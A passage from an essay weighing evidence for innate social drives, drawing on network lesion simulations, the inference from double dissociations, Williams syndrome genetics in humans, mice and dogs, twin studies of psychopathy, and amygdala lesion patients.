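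Back-up strategies can also produce a dissociation. A man with an injured right hand can pick fruit with his left but can't write on a blackboard, and a man with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit, although people normally use their right hand and legs for both tasks. Social life also allows many back-up strategies. For example, a psychopath who has learned good manners may seem considerate at the office but not at home.

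### Double dissociations in a single network

Computer models made these possibilities harder to dismiss. A connectionist network has simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and it learns a task by adjusting those strengths over many examples. A researcher can delete some connections and compare the damaged network with a patient.

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined a network that he and Shallice had built to imitate a reading disorder. It could read 40 words. Among patients, PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones, while CAV could read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. Damage to the network could also impair either kind of word more, although no part of it was reserved for either. Its forward connections turned a spelling into a rough meaning, which a loop of further connections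 then refined. Removing 20 per cent of the connections from the spelling units mainly damaged the reading of abstract words. Removing 70 per cent of the connections from the meaning units into the loop did more harm to concrete words. Concrete words have more features of meaning, so the trained network relied more on the loop to read them and more on the forward connections to read abstract words.

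On this description the network still has two parts with different jobs. John Bullinaria, a computer scientist, thinks the disagreement is partly over whether to call them modules, and in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) he suggests that everyone avoid the word. But damage to each pathway only tended to produce the matching deficit. Malharin and Magnuson (2023) point out in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network* that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were lost. So someone who knew only that a network had lost its concrete words could not safely say where the damage was.

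Malharin and Magnuson then trained ten simpler networks, each with one set of units for sound and one for meaning. Removing connections between sound and meaning gave some networks a deficit for concrete words and others a deficit for abstract words, at every level of damage from 10 to 80 per cent. Removing connections among the meaning units impaired only concrete words. The damage did reveal something about how the networks divided the work, but only because the researchers could repeat it many times, which nobody can do with a patient.

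Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, took this further with a network that produced English plurals and past tenses. They damaged one trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3 per cent of its original connections, so the simulated patients differed only in which connections they had lost. Scores on regular verbs formed a lopsided bell curve, and scores on different kinds of word were only loosely correlated, so some damaged networks did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, while others did the opposite. Juola and Plunkett compare this to what a neurologist sees in an emergency ward, where most head injuries produce an unremarkable mixture of symptoms and the patients described in journals come from the edges of the distribution.

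Bullinaria objects that many such results come from using networks that are too small. With few units, a single connection can carry more than the whole net signal reaching an output, so losing it shifts performance sharply in an arbitrary direction. In his own larger networks, these double dissociations became single ones. He found that avoiding the problem may take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of internal units. Juola and Plunkett's network had 200 internal units for 3,226 words, so the objection may apply to it. Bullinaria allows one exception, which is that frequent irregular words and rare regular ones can doubly dissociate even in a large network without separate parts, because frequency and regularity each protect a word from damage.

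A bigger version of the experiment shows how rare the pattern can be. Plunkett and Bandelow damaged a similar network 13,720 times, removing 1 per cent of the connections each time. Under a strict definition, 126 of the damaged networks kept their regular verbs and lost their irregular ones, and exactly one did the reverse. The chance that two damaged networks picked at random would form a double dissociation is

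2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

which is the figure Davies gives. This seems to vindicate the classical inference, because a single-route system would almost never produce such a pair. But neurologists don't pick their patients at random. Someone who could examine all 13,720 networks would find 126 such pairs, every one of them containing the same odd network. A patient whom researchers chose for the location of her injury is therefore better evidence than one whom they noticed, out of thousands, for her peculiar profile.

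Researchers can also select cases after a patient fails to show a clean dissociation. A researcher who believes the mind has separate parts can call the patient impure, add an exclusion criterion and look for a purer case. Since any real patient has some other problem, the search can go on indefinitely, and each new group of pure cases can be used to argue for dividing the mind further. A study of psychopathy could similarly exclude anxious men, then abused men, then men with head injuries, until the few who remained fitted the theory.

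In the simulation closest to Byrnes's theory, which Davies describes, Kello and colleagues trained a network with the gain on its internal units set to 1, then changed only the gain, without removing any connections. At low gain the network handled unfamiliar items better than exceptions to the rules, and at high gain it did the opposite. Byrnes's low-arousal account of psychopathy also relies on a gain, and two patients with gains at opposite extremes could look as if they were missing different parts.

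### A stricter test

In 1988, Dunn and Kirsner proposed a pattern that is harder to explain away, the reversed association, in which two measures rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. The scores here are invented.

| Person | Distress at a stranger's pain | Wish for a stranger's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 20 |
| Ben | 60 | 70 |
| Carla | 65 | 30 |

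Ben's and Carla's scores alone form a crossover. A single underlying quantity could produce it by raising distress and lowering the wish for approval. Ana's scores rule that out, because both measures rise from Ana to Ben. Dunn and Kirsner showed that no single process can produce such a pattern if each measure is monotonic, meaning that it only rises or only falls as the process gets stronger.

Byrnes's theory breaks the condition that both measures be monotonic. Suppose Ana has the low arousal he attributes to sociopaths, Ben has an ordinary amount, and Carla has the easily triggered arousal he attributes to many autistic people. As arousal increases from Ana to Carla, distress at other people's pain rises and levels off, while the wish for approval rises and then falls. A single circuit that varies in roughly one respect would therefore produce a reversed association, so even this test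 could not count against his theory unless someone first showed that both measures met the condition.

Kadlec and van Rooij show in *Beyond Existence* that a reversed association can come from two processes even when one completely determines the other. In a version of their example, the first process has strength p and the second always has strength −p². One test score equals p, and the other equals the sum of the two strengths, p − p². As p goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, the first score climbs steadily, while the second goes from 0.16 to 0.25 and back to 0.16. There are two processes, but an engineer could not adjust the second without changing the first.

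### Breaking a games console

In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), Jonas and Kording tried neuroscientists' methods on a device that engineers already understand, the 6502 processor. They used an exact simulation of the chip, which has 3,510 transistors and ran early Atari games, and treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as its behaviours. They disabled transistors and checked which games still worked. According to a 2016 post with the same title on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, disabling some transistors crashed one game and left the others running.

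If disabling one transistor crashes only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another crashes only *Space Invaders*, the result is a double dissociation, with damage in different places, as Teuber required. But the chip has no part dedicated to *Donkey Kong*, because its transistors carry out small steps of arithmetic and control that any program can use. The lesions showed which transistors a game needed, but not what those transistors did. In *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas told Science News that the gulf between these two kinds of knowledge is "incredibly vast". *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a systematic lesioning of a simple electrical system with separate modules, and argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal modules even when they exist.

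Chips and brains differ in many ways (Medical Xpress, 2017), and Jonas and Kording did not try every method that neuroscientists use. The most important difference for drives is that engineers designed the 6502 to run any program, whereas the circuits of the Steering Subsystem have particular jobs, if Byrnes is right. Damage to one of those circuits should then be much easier to interpret, but on his theory SM's damage was elsewhere.

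### Shifting the odds

Davies accepts nearly all the counterexamples and still defends the method. In his view, cognitive neuropsychologists never really relied on a rule that leads from a double dissociation to separate parts. They were looking for the best explanation of their evidence, as other scientists do, and the networks lengthened the list of explanations that they had to compare. A double dissociation can still favour one explanation over another:

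odds after = odds before × (chance of the pattern with two routes ÷ chance with one route)

Davies imagines a simplified brain with only two places where damage can occur. He supposes that if one route performs both tasks, two patients will show a double dissociation one time in a thousand. If there are two routes, both may be spread through the whole brain, and the chance is still one in a thousand. Alternatively, each route may have its own place, and the chance is one in ten if the patients have damage in different places and zero if they have damage in the same place. If these two arrangements are given equal weight, the chance with two routes is 0.0255, which is 25.5 times the chance with one. If a scan shows that the patients have damage in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5. This increase depends on people's brains having the same layout.

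A factor of 25.5 would leave someone who began with even odds fairly confident of two routes, but someone who had thought a single route 100 times more likely would still favour it by about four to one. Davies made up the inputs for illustration, and they apply to two patients whom nobody chose for their profiles. If researchers had searched thousands of cases for the strangest pair, they might be nearly as likely to find one if the brain had one route as if it had two, and the factor would fall towards 1.

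The factor also depends on which explanations are being compared. A psychopath with a normal appetite and very little sympathy would count against the idea that he feels everything faintly, but wouldn't help distinguish a missing sympathy drive from a low gain on all social rewards, since both explanations predict that pattern.

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) asked which mental structures researchers could ever tell apart by studying patients, given what they already assume. He thought the quarrel over double dissociations was about the wrong question. One of his abstract diagrams could represent a person hearing or seeing words and then saying or writing them. This gives four abilities: repeating, taking dictation, reading aloud and copying. If all four pass through one hub, a patient who can repeat and copy must have both inputs, the hub and both outputs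 in working order, so she can also read aloud and take dictation. A patient who can do everything except read aloud would therefore rule out the hub, so a single dissociation can refute a specific model, as KF's case did.

Glymour's argument works only if damage to a part destroys every ability that uses it. If reading aloud demands the most from the hub, mild damage to the hub could produce exactly the same deficits. Once he allowed for partial damage, Glymour judged identifying structure from patterns of deficits "hopeless" without good independent evidence of how demanding each task is. The equivalent for Byrnes's circuit would be evidence of how strong a signal each social reaction needs to occur. That evidence could matter a great deal for interpreting Phoebe, who reacts only when someone looks straight at her.

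### From abilities to drives

All of this concerns abilities. KF, for example, tried to repeat the digits and couldn't. People with different drives find different things rewarding, and a man with no sympathy may still be able to comfort a crying woman if somebody pays him to.

Shallice's test assumes that more damage never improves performance. This is reasonable for digits, where there is a right answer, but there is no right amount of friendliness to strangers. Losing one drive can increase behaviour that the drive was inhibiting, as a loss of wariness might increase friendliness in SM or a child with Williams syndrome. Glymour left inhibiting connections out of his analysis, and noted that with them an injury could give someone a capacity that healthy people lack. Drives inhibit one another all the time. The man at the office fridge would take his colleague's sandwich if his social drives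 weakened or if he grew hungry enough.

Researchers can also mistake a difference in drive for a difference in ability, as Byrnes suspected had happened in Blair's game. If they compared one of the psychopaths with a player who had the opposite pattern, they might report a double dissociation between two kinds of learning when the two players only wanted different things.

An experimenter could get round both difficulties by measuring each drive against something that isn't social. They could ask people how many minutes they would keep a hand in iced water to spare a stranger an electric shock, and how many to avoid a stranger's contempt. Suppose most people said ten minutes for the shock and six for the contempt. A man who said zero and six would seem to lack sympathy, while a man who said one minute for the shock and 36 seconds for the contempt would seem to have a low gain on both drives.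 But Byrnes's two people with identical circuits would also give different answers, because they had learned different things from those circuits. And if psychopaths feel their own discomfort less than other people do, as Millidge suggests, they would accept more minutes in the water for the same amount of sympathy, so the experimenter would also have to measure how much each person minds the cold.

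## What do genetic findings add?

It is hard to tell from tests of adults which of a person's differences came first, but a genetic difference was there from conception. If children who lack a certain stretch of DNA are unusually friendly, neither their friendliness nor their upbringing can have caused the loss. Williams syndrome is the clearest case because doctors know exactly which stretch is missing. Psychopathy is also partly genetic, but researchers have found almost none of the genes involved, so its genetics support much weaker conclusions.

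### One copy or three

The deletion in Williams syndrome leaves a person with one copy, instead of the usual two, of 26 to 28 neighbouring genes in region 7q11.23 of chromosome 7. The syndrome affects about one baby in 7,500, and about 95 per cent of cases involve the same loss of 1.5 million DNA letters (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective*).

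Nearly identical sequences flank the region. When eggs or sperm form, paired chromosomes exchange pieces, and these sequences sometimes misalign. One chromosome then loses the region, and another can end up with two copies of it. A child who inherits the chromosome with two copies has three copies of the genes in total, a condition called 7q11.23 duplication syndrome. The comparison below comes from Chen and colleagues and from *Transcription Factor 2I Regulates Neuronal Development via TRPC3 in 7q11.23 Disorder Models* (2018).

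| | One copy (Williams syndrome) | Three copies (duplication syndrome) |
|---|---|---|
| Sociability | Very friendly to strangers | Autism in some people |
| Social anxiety | Low | High |
| Speech | Relatively strong | Delayed |
| Other anxiety | High | High |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | Common | Common |
| Intellectual disability | Mild to moderate | Mild to moderate |

The deletion alone can't rule out that the friendliness is a side effect of almost any disturbance to the growing brain. An extra copy also disturbs the brain, and both changes seem to cause the kinds of problems in the last three rows, but they have opposite effects in the first three. From contrasts like these, Crespi and Hurd (2014), in *Cognitive-behavioral phenotypes of Williams syndrome are associated with genetic variation*, inferred that the region contains genes whose dose matters to social behaviour.

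This strengthens the case, though it is hard to say by how much. If dose were irrelevant, an extra copy might still have raised sociability, lowered it or left it alone, so finding the opposite of Williams syndrome is perhaps two or three times as likely if dose matters as if it doesn't, which is useful but not overwhelming evidence. Doctors also tend to test for a duplication because a child already has problems such as late speech, so they may miss sociable carriers. And the two syndromes are not exact opposites. *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome* (2026) describes people with the deletion who have trouble with give and take in conversation, and a subgroup whose difficulties overlap with autism.

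Even a perfect mirror image would leave open whether the dose controls an attraction to people or a wariness of them.

### The search for the gene

A few people have lost only part of the region deleted in Williams syndrome. *The sociability spectrum*, a 2020 review, reports that people who keep both copies of the gene GTF2I, but lose others nearby, are not unusually sociable. They still have the syndrome's typical face and poor spatial skills, which researchers mostly attribute to a neighbouring gene, GTF2IRD1. Other people with short deletions have a normal IQ and altered social behaviour, and *Role of Splice Variants of Gtf2i* cites them as further evidence of GTF2I's role. Low intelligence alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the syndrome's friendliness.

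These patients are rare, though, and Chen and colleagues complain that different studies gave them different tests. According to *Exome sequencing of 85 Williams–Beuren syndrome cases rules out coding variation*, the only firm link between a single gene and a feature of the syndrome is between ELN and the heart and blood-vessel problems. The same study found that differences in the protein-coding parts of their other genes are not a major reason why some people with the deletion are more sociable than others.

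Mice have the same genes in a matching region, so researchers can delete them selectively. (Gtf2i is the mouse gene and GTF2I the human one.) Mice missing one copy of the half that includes Gtf2i are more sociable, while mice missing one copy of the other half mainly have cognitive problems. *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model* (2023) reports that in mice missing one copy of the whole region, adding Gtf2ird1 back improved some movement tasks but did not affect their increased sociability. Adding Gtf2i to the hippocampus partly reversed that increase.

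That makes Gtf2i the leading candidate, but other genes probably contribute. Chen and colleagues report that mice with one working copy each of Gtf2i and Gtf2ird1 were more sociable than mice with a single affected gene, but less sociable than mice missing the whole region.

### Mice that work for company

Most tests of sociability record how long one mouse spends near another, which could reflect curiosity, poor memory or a lack of alternatives. In *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i*, Martin, Iceberg and Allaf (2017) instead had male mice press a lever to open a door for 15 seconds, which let them meet another mouse through a wire grid. Each opening required three more presses than the one before. The most presses a mouse made for one opening before giving up averaged 46.6 in mice with one copy of Gtf2i and 23.9 in their ordinary siblings.

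In another test, one lever brought company and a second brought sweetened milk.

| Average presses | For company | For milk |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Gtf2i | 136 | 198 |
| Two copies | 113 | 330 |

The mice with one copy made about 41 per cent of their presses for company, and their siblings about 26 per cent. Martin and colleagues point out that the mice can't just have been more motivated in general, since they worked less for food. That is a fair point, but most of the shift came from the mice wanting less milk, and 23 extra presses for company can hardly have displaced 132 presses for milk. If the missing copy had changed only a social drive, the mice should have wanted milk about as much as their siblings did.

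The experiment also failed to reproduce the mirror-image pattern seen in humans. Mice with three copies of the gene made up to 26.0 presses for company and their siblings 28.2, which is no real difference, although earlier work had found that the amount of the protein rises steadily with the number of copies. With only ten three-copy mice, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Martin and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Carolyn Mervis and others that linked extra copies to separation anxiety in both mice and people. But separation anxiety concerns the loss of someone familiar, and a toddler who has it can still be friendly to strangers.

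### Slow wiring

Mouse embryos with no Gtf2i die before birth, so Barak, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Neuronal deletion of Gtf2i, associated with Williams syndrome*, removed both copies only from excitatory neurons of the forebrain, mainly in the cortex and hippocampus. The mice grew up more sociable, but also more anxious in open spaces, clumsier on an uneven ladder, and more likely to back down when they met another mouse head-on in a narrow tube.

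To find out why, the team measured which genes had become less active in the cortex. About 70 per cent of these genes were related to myelin, the fatty sheath that lets nerve fibres carry signals quickly. This was surprising because the cells that make myelin still had Gtf2i. The neurons without the gene had somehow impaired the development of those cells. Fewer of them matured, the sheaths were thinner, and signals took longer to cross from one side of the brain to the other.

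Two drugs then brought the mice's preference for company down to normal. Clemastine, given for two weeks, thickened the myelin. A single treatment with 4-aminopyridine, which helps nerve fibres conduct without adding myelin, had the same effect on behaviour. So at least part of the sociability came from how the brain was working at the time rather than from a permanent developmental fault. Frontal cortex taken after death from three people with Williams syndrome also had thinner myelin.

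An engineer looking for a reward for meeting strangers would find slow wiring instead. If Byrnes is right about the brain, the result is even weaker evidence for such a reward, because the mice had lost the gene in parts of the Learning Subsystem but kept it in the hypothalamus and brainstem circuits behind the innate drives. Losing the gene may still affect those circuits indirectly. A follow-up, *Altered White Matter and microRNA Expression in a Murine Model* (2022), traced fewer nerve fibres in several pathways of these mice, including one that connects the amygdala with the hypothalamus. But in that case the loss would change the input to a drive, and the drive itself could be normal.

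The myelin explanation also has gaps. Both drugs act throughout the brain, so neither shows which connection matters. When other researchers stripped myelin from normal mice with a toxin, one group saw more social contact and another saw less, so slow conduction in general doesn't reliably make mice friendly.

### Friendliness without more sympathy

People with Williams syndrome reportedly react strongly to other people's feelings as well as liking company. This could mean that they have a higher gain on all their social rewards. In the toy formula from earlier, one could add a reward C for company:

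R = H + P + g × (S + A + C)

Raising g would strengthen sympathy and approval along with the pleasure of company, while raising C alone would leave sympathy unchanged.

*Unaltered empathy-related behaviors in Williams–Beuren syndrome mouse models* (Cha et al., 2026) reports an experiment that bears on this question, although the paper does not frame it that way. Mice watched another mouse receive electric shocks to its feet, which usually makes observers freeze in fear even though they are not shocked themselves. Twelve mice missing the half of the region that includes Gtf2i froze about as much as nine ordinary siblings. They also spent about as long touching and grooming a companion that had been shocked. Mice missing the other half showed no difference either.

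So and colleagues suggest that people with Williams syndrome may seem more empathic because they are less inhibited around others, and that their basic mechanisms of empathy are the same as anyone's. In the formula, this counts against a rise in g. It also fits Byrnes's view that the drive to spend time with people is separate from the circuit behind sympathy. But the evidence is thin. A study of a dozen mice might miss a moderate increase, and the mice lacked only half the region. A mouse that catches another's fear also may not mind that the other suffers. It may freeze because whatever is hurting its neighbour could hurt it next.

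### Friendly dogs

Dogs provide a different kind of evidence, because people bred them for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. An early comparison of dogs and wolves across about 48,000 genetic markers identified a spot near the gene WBSCR17, in the dog's version of the Williams region. In 2017 Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues examined this region in detail, comparing dogs with wolves that were used to people. According to *WBSCR Locus* (2025), they found 89 places where mobile DNA had inserted itself, four of which were associated with how much attention an animal paid to people. One was in GTF2I, one in GTF2IRD1 and two in WBSCR17.

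The same small region is linked to friendliness in people, mice and dogs, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But two of the four insertions are in WBSCR17, which the usual human deletion does not remove. In *Canine hyper-sociability structural variants associated with altered three-dimensional chromatin state*, Tandon, Kubinyi and colleagues (2024) found that the insertions accompany changes in how the surrounding DNA folds, so an insertion might affect genes other than the one it sits in. They also warn that many genes shape behaviour and that each gene has many functions.

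It is also unclear which trait differed between the dogs. A dog may attend to people because it finds them rewarding, or the attention may come first and make people rewarding. *The sociability spectrum* presents the friendliness of dogs as a juvenile trait that lasts into adulthood. On that view, breeders may have favoured animals that never developed an adult wolf's wariness, and explaining the friendliness would not require a new fondness for people.

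### Psychopathy is heritable, but nobody has found the genes

Psychopathy has no equivalent of the missing stretch of chromosome 7. Most of the genetic evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their DNA, and fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, a rough estimate of heritability is

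heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If the correlations were, for example, 0.70 and 0.40, heritability would be 0.60, meaning that genetic differences would account for 60 per cent of the variation in that population.

In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues applied a version of this method to seven-year-old British twins whose teachers had rated them. They studied callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt and little concern for others, which researchers treat as a forerunner of psychopathy. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* lists their results. Genes accounted for about 67 per cent of the gap between very callous children and the average child. For antisocial behaviour, the figure was 81 per cent (margin of error 50 to 112) among callous children and 30 per cent (−10 to 70) among the others. This suggests that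 children can behave badly for different reasons, much as Byrnes suspects of adults with antisocial personality disorder, but the margins are wide and overlap, so the true figures could be the same.

"Callous-unemotional" may also be more than one trait. *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits* (Henry, Pingault and colleagues, 2015) analysed parents' ratings of 5,092 pairs of 16-year-old twins. The best-fitting model had one general factor and two further factors that were unrelated to each other, one for being callous and uncaring and one for showing little emotion. Only callousness resembles a lack of sympathy, because someone who rarely shows emotion may still feel a lot.

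A high heritability does not prove that a trait comes from an innate drive. The genome gives practically everyone two eyes, yet the heritability of having two eyes is close to zero because people hardly vary. An innate drive of equal strength in everyone would also have a heritability of zero. Conversely, short-sightedness is partly genetic, and a short-sighted child may come to dislike ball games because he keeps missing the ball. His dislike would be heritable without any innate drive specific to ball games. A missing sympathy drive, a low gain, poor attention to faces and a learned habit of looking away could all produce the same figure of 67 per cent. Adoption studies can check some of the twin method's assumptions about upbringing, but they can't identify the mechanism either.

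Finding the genes would help, because researchers could then see where in the brain they are active. A genome-wide association study tests which of a huge number of common DNA variants go with a trait. *The Genetic Architecture of Self-Reported Psychopathy in Adults* (Tubbs, Mallard and colleagues, 2026) was the first large one on psychopathy, with questionnaires from up to 10,558 people. Common variants together accounted for 12 to 14 per cent of the variation, but no single variant passed the statistical threshold. Presumably a great many variants each make a tiny difference. An earlier study of 3,217 people with alcohol dependence, *Genome-wide association study of antisocial personality disorder diagnostic criteria* (2023), found one variant that only just passed.

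Tubbs and colleagues could still estimate how far the genetic influences on psychopathy overlap with those on other traits. The genetic correlation with antisocial behaviour was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same influences, so the two are at least partly different things. The highest correlation with any psychiatric disorder was with borderline personality disorder. That would be surprising if psychopathy were mainly a matter of low arousal, because people with borderline personality disorder tend to have intense, unstable emotions. But the questionnaire also covers impulsive behaviour, which is common in both conditions, and the sample included unusually many people with mood disorders. The overlap may therefore have little to do with how people react to a stranger's distress.

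### From a gene to a drive

GTF2I has too many effects to be called a gene for friendliness. Its protein controls the activity of many other genes and is present in brain areas that handle reward, in the amygdala, and well outside the brain. *Deletion of Gtf2i via Systemic Administration of AAV-PHP.eB Virus Increases Social Behavior* (2023) lists bleeding in the brain, malformed blood vessels and skull defects among the effects of losing the gene in mice. *Gtf2i-encoded transcription factor Tfii-i regulates myelination via Sox10 and Mbp regulatory elements* (2025) reports that variants of the human gene are associated with autoimmune disease and a cancer of the thymus. *Neuronal Gtf2i deletion alters mitochondrial and autophagic properties* (2023) found that neurons without the gene have abnormal mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Any of the changes in the brain could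 affect social behavior, but none of them looks much like a term in a reward function.

Genetics can still exclude some explanations of the friendliness in Williams syndrome. The friendliness can't start with upbringing, although learning may well reinforce it later, since a child who runs up to everyone will get a lot of smiles. General fearlessness doesn't explain it either, because three groups of mice were all more sociable but differed in how anxious they were. Barak's mice were more anxious than normal, Martin's were about as anxious as their siblings, and the mice in *A Del(5Ncf1-Fkbp6) mouse model of Williams syndrome* (2025), which lack one copy of nearly the whole region, seemed less fearful.

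The remaining explanations are harder to separate. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* (2023) seems to support a strong social reward, but people who pay close attention to faces would also learn well from social feedback. Even the mice that worked twice as hard for company might not have liked it any more than their siblings did. Suppose the value of meeting another mouse is 10 units of attraction minus 4 of wariness, or 6. Raising attraction to 12 or cutting wariness to 2 would increase that value to 8. The mouse would press the lever equally often in either case, but an engineer would want to add something to the reward function in the first case and weaken something in the second.

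Familiarity might help distinguish low wariness from a greater liking for company, since wariness should fade as two mice get to know each other, while a liking for company should last. Martin and colleagues put the same young mouse into an adult's cage four times, for a minute each time. Adults with one copy of Gtf2i investigated it clearly more than their siblings did on the second visit, but by the third the difference had gone. Low wariness would produce this pattern, but so would a greater interest in newcomers, and there were only eight mice in each group.

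## What do brain lesions add?

The deletion behind Williams syndrome affects much of the body from conception, so it is hard to say where in the brain the friendliness arises. A burst blood vessel, by contrast, can destroy one small area of the brain in a fifty-year-old woman who has led an ordinary life. If she then stops caring about strangers, and people with damage elsewhere in the brain don't, the lost tissue probably contributed to her concern.

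### What damage can show

Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but a region can be active without being necessary. Many regions respond when healthy people share another person's emotion, so *Inability to empathize* (Hillis, 2013) reviews patients with localised brain injuries to identify which regions empathy depends on.

Brain scans and lesion studies can lead to different conclusions. In the framing effect, people choose differently when an experimenter describes the same gamble as a possible loss instead of a possible gain. Two scanning studies had linked this effect to activity in the amygdala. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* (2010), Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues then tested two patients whose amygdalae had degenerated completely because of Urbach-Wiethe disease. Both still showed the framing effect. They gambled more than other people overall,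 so losing the amygdala did change their choices, but not in the way the scans suggested.

Talmi and colleagues also allowed that the disease may not be a clean test of what the amygdala does, because these patients have had it since birth and their brains may have developed other ways of doing the same work. Damage in one region can also go with unusual activity in others. *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception* compared 12 healthy people with five patients who had lost only the basolateral amygdala, the part that receives most of the information from the cortex. When the patients saw threatening faces and bodies, the tips of their temporal lobes were less active than normal and parts of their prefrontal cortex were more active. Any of these regions could be responsible for a change in behaviour.

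Injuries also cut nerve fibres that only pass through the damaged area. Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman who survived an iron bar passing through his skull in 1848, is the textbook example of frontal damage changing someone's character. But the bar also destroyed much of his white matter, which connects distant brain regions, according to *Understanding Emotions*. Dolan (2025), in *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior highlight importance of white matter tract*, describes a study in which people who turned to crime after a brain injury were especially likely to have damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres between the frontal and temporal lobes. If damage to this bundle contributes to criminal behaviour, an injury anywhere along it could have the same effect, and the cortex next to the injury might have little to do with crime.

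### SM and the missing fear

Ralph Adolphs and colleagues described SM's trouble with faces in 1994. She could not identify fear in photographs or draw a frightened face, although she could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* adds that people who lose the amygdala later in life recognise fearful faces normally, whereas SM's damage began very early. One suggestion was therefore that people need the amygdala to learn about fear, but not to use what they have learned.

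In 2005, Adolphs and colleagues found that SM did not look at the eyes of emotional faces. Wide eyes are one of the main signs of fear. *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* recounts that once the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as anyone else. This counts against the idea that she had never learned what fear looks like, because then knowing where to look would not have helped her. It fits the explanation in which the man on the railway platform has ordinary drives but never receives the relevant input.

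Still, something must make most people look at eyes without instruction. *Amygdala lesions in rhesus macaques decrease attention to threat* reports that monkeys with damaged amygdalae also looked at eyes less than other monkeys, and suggests that the amygdala may give value to social cues such as gaze. If so, SM's inattention to eyes may result from a loss of interest in them, and "attention" and "reward" are not really competing explanations of her case. SM may also be unusual, since about half the patients with amygdala damage in published reports recognise fear normally, according to *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*.

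In 2013, Justin Feinstein and colleagues tested whether people with damage to both amygdalae could feel fear at all. They had them breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. The patients panicked, and did so more often than healthy people. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* interprets this as a sign that a healthy amygdala may help inhibit panic.

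The result fits Byrnes's theory. Carbon dioxide reaches the brain through the blood, like the hormones that control hunger, so an inborn alarm could respond to it without learning. A person has to see and recognise a snake before it can frighten them. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* mentions the hypothalamus and parts of the brainstem among the regions that may produce the reaction to carbon dioxide, and both belong to Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. These patients may have kept the alarm and lost some of what normally sets it off. An engineer who read only the 1994 paper could easily have decided that SM lacked a fear component and written one, but the more useful lesson was about how an agent finds out that something is dangerous.

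### Generous to strangers and selfish with them

A group of South African patients with Urbach-Wiethe disease have lost the basolateral part of the amygdala, but the central and medial parts still work. In *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage* (2013), van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues had some of these patients play a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to send to a stranger, the experimenter multiplies it, and the stranger decides how much to return. The patients sent nearly twice as much as healthy players did.

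Van Honk reports evidence against recklessness, excessive optimism and excessive trust as explanations for the patients' behaviour. The patients took ordinary risks when no other person was involved, did not expect more money back, and did not rate people as more trustworthy. Patients with damage to the whole amygdala, by contrast, rate strangers as more trustworthy and approachable than other people do. The 2013 paper concludes that the basolateral amygdala helps people use social behaviour as a means to an end, so the patients were closer to giving their money away than investing it.

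A later experiment from the same research group makes that conclusion harder to accept. Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, measured how generosity falls as the other person becomes more distant. Psychologists often describe this fall with a simple formula:

value of giving someone 10 euros = 10 ÷ (1 + k × N)

where N is the person's place on a list that runs from the giver's closest friend to a near-stranger, and k sets how steeply generosity falls. Suppose k is 0.01 for most people and 0.05 for a patient. Both value a gift to their closest friend at almost 10, but for someone in hundredth place, most people's value is 5 and the patient's is 1.7. The real patients showed roughly this pattern. They were as generous as other people to close friends but more selfish towards acquaintances and strangers, as Neuroscience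 News' *Brain Region Found to Regulate Social Generosity* puts it.

So people with basolateral damage gave strangers more money in one experiment and less in the other. The difference may come from the risk of betrayal, which only the trust game involves. A player who expects to get nothing back but doesn't mind being cheated could send a stranger a lot of money without being kinder than average. *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* also found high investments, in people with damage to a different area, and similarly suggests that they don't anticipate how bad betrayal would feel. An earlier study of patients with that kind of damage found no difference in trust. People with basolateral damage may also fail to learn from being cheated. Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues (2019) conclude in the title of their paper that the basolateral amygdala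 "Is Indispensable for Social Experiential Learning", meaning learning from experience whom to trust.

An engineer who relied on either experiment alone would be misled. The trust game suggests that the patients lack a drive to be wary, and the discounting experiment suggests that they lack sympathy for strangers. Kalenscher and colleagues found that differences in empathy could not explain the steeper fall in generosity. They think the basolateral amygdala adjusts generosity to social distance by settling conflicts between selfish and altruistic motives. In Byrnes's circuit, losing that function would change how much another person seems to matter but leave the social drive itself intact. All of this evidence comes from very few patients, and some may have taken part in more than one study, since van Honk is an author of all three papers.

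### Is this what psychopathy looks like?

Many psychologists have suspected that psychopathy involves a poorly working amygdala. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* compares people with psychopathy to people with amygdala damage. Both groups startle less under threat than other people, sweat less when they expect something unpleasant, learn poorly from unpleasant events, and have trouble recognising fearful faces. Psychopathic traits are also associated with looking less at the eyes of emotional faces, even in men who have never been in prison.

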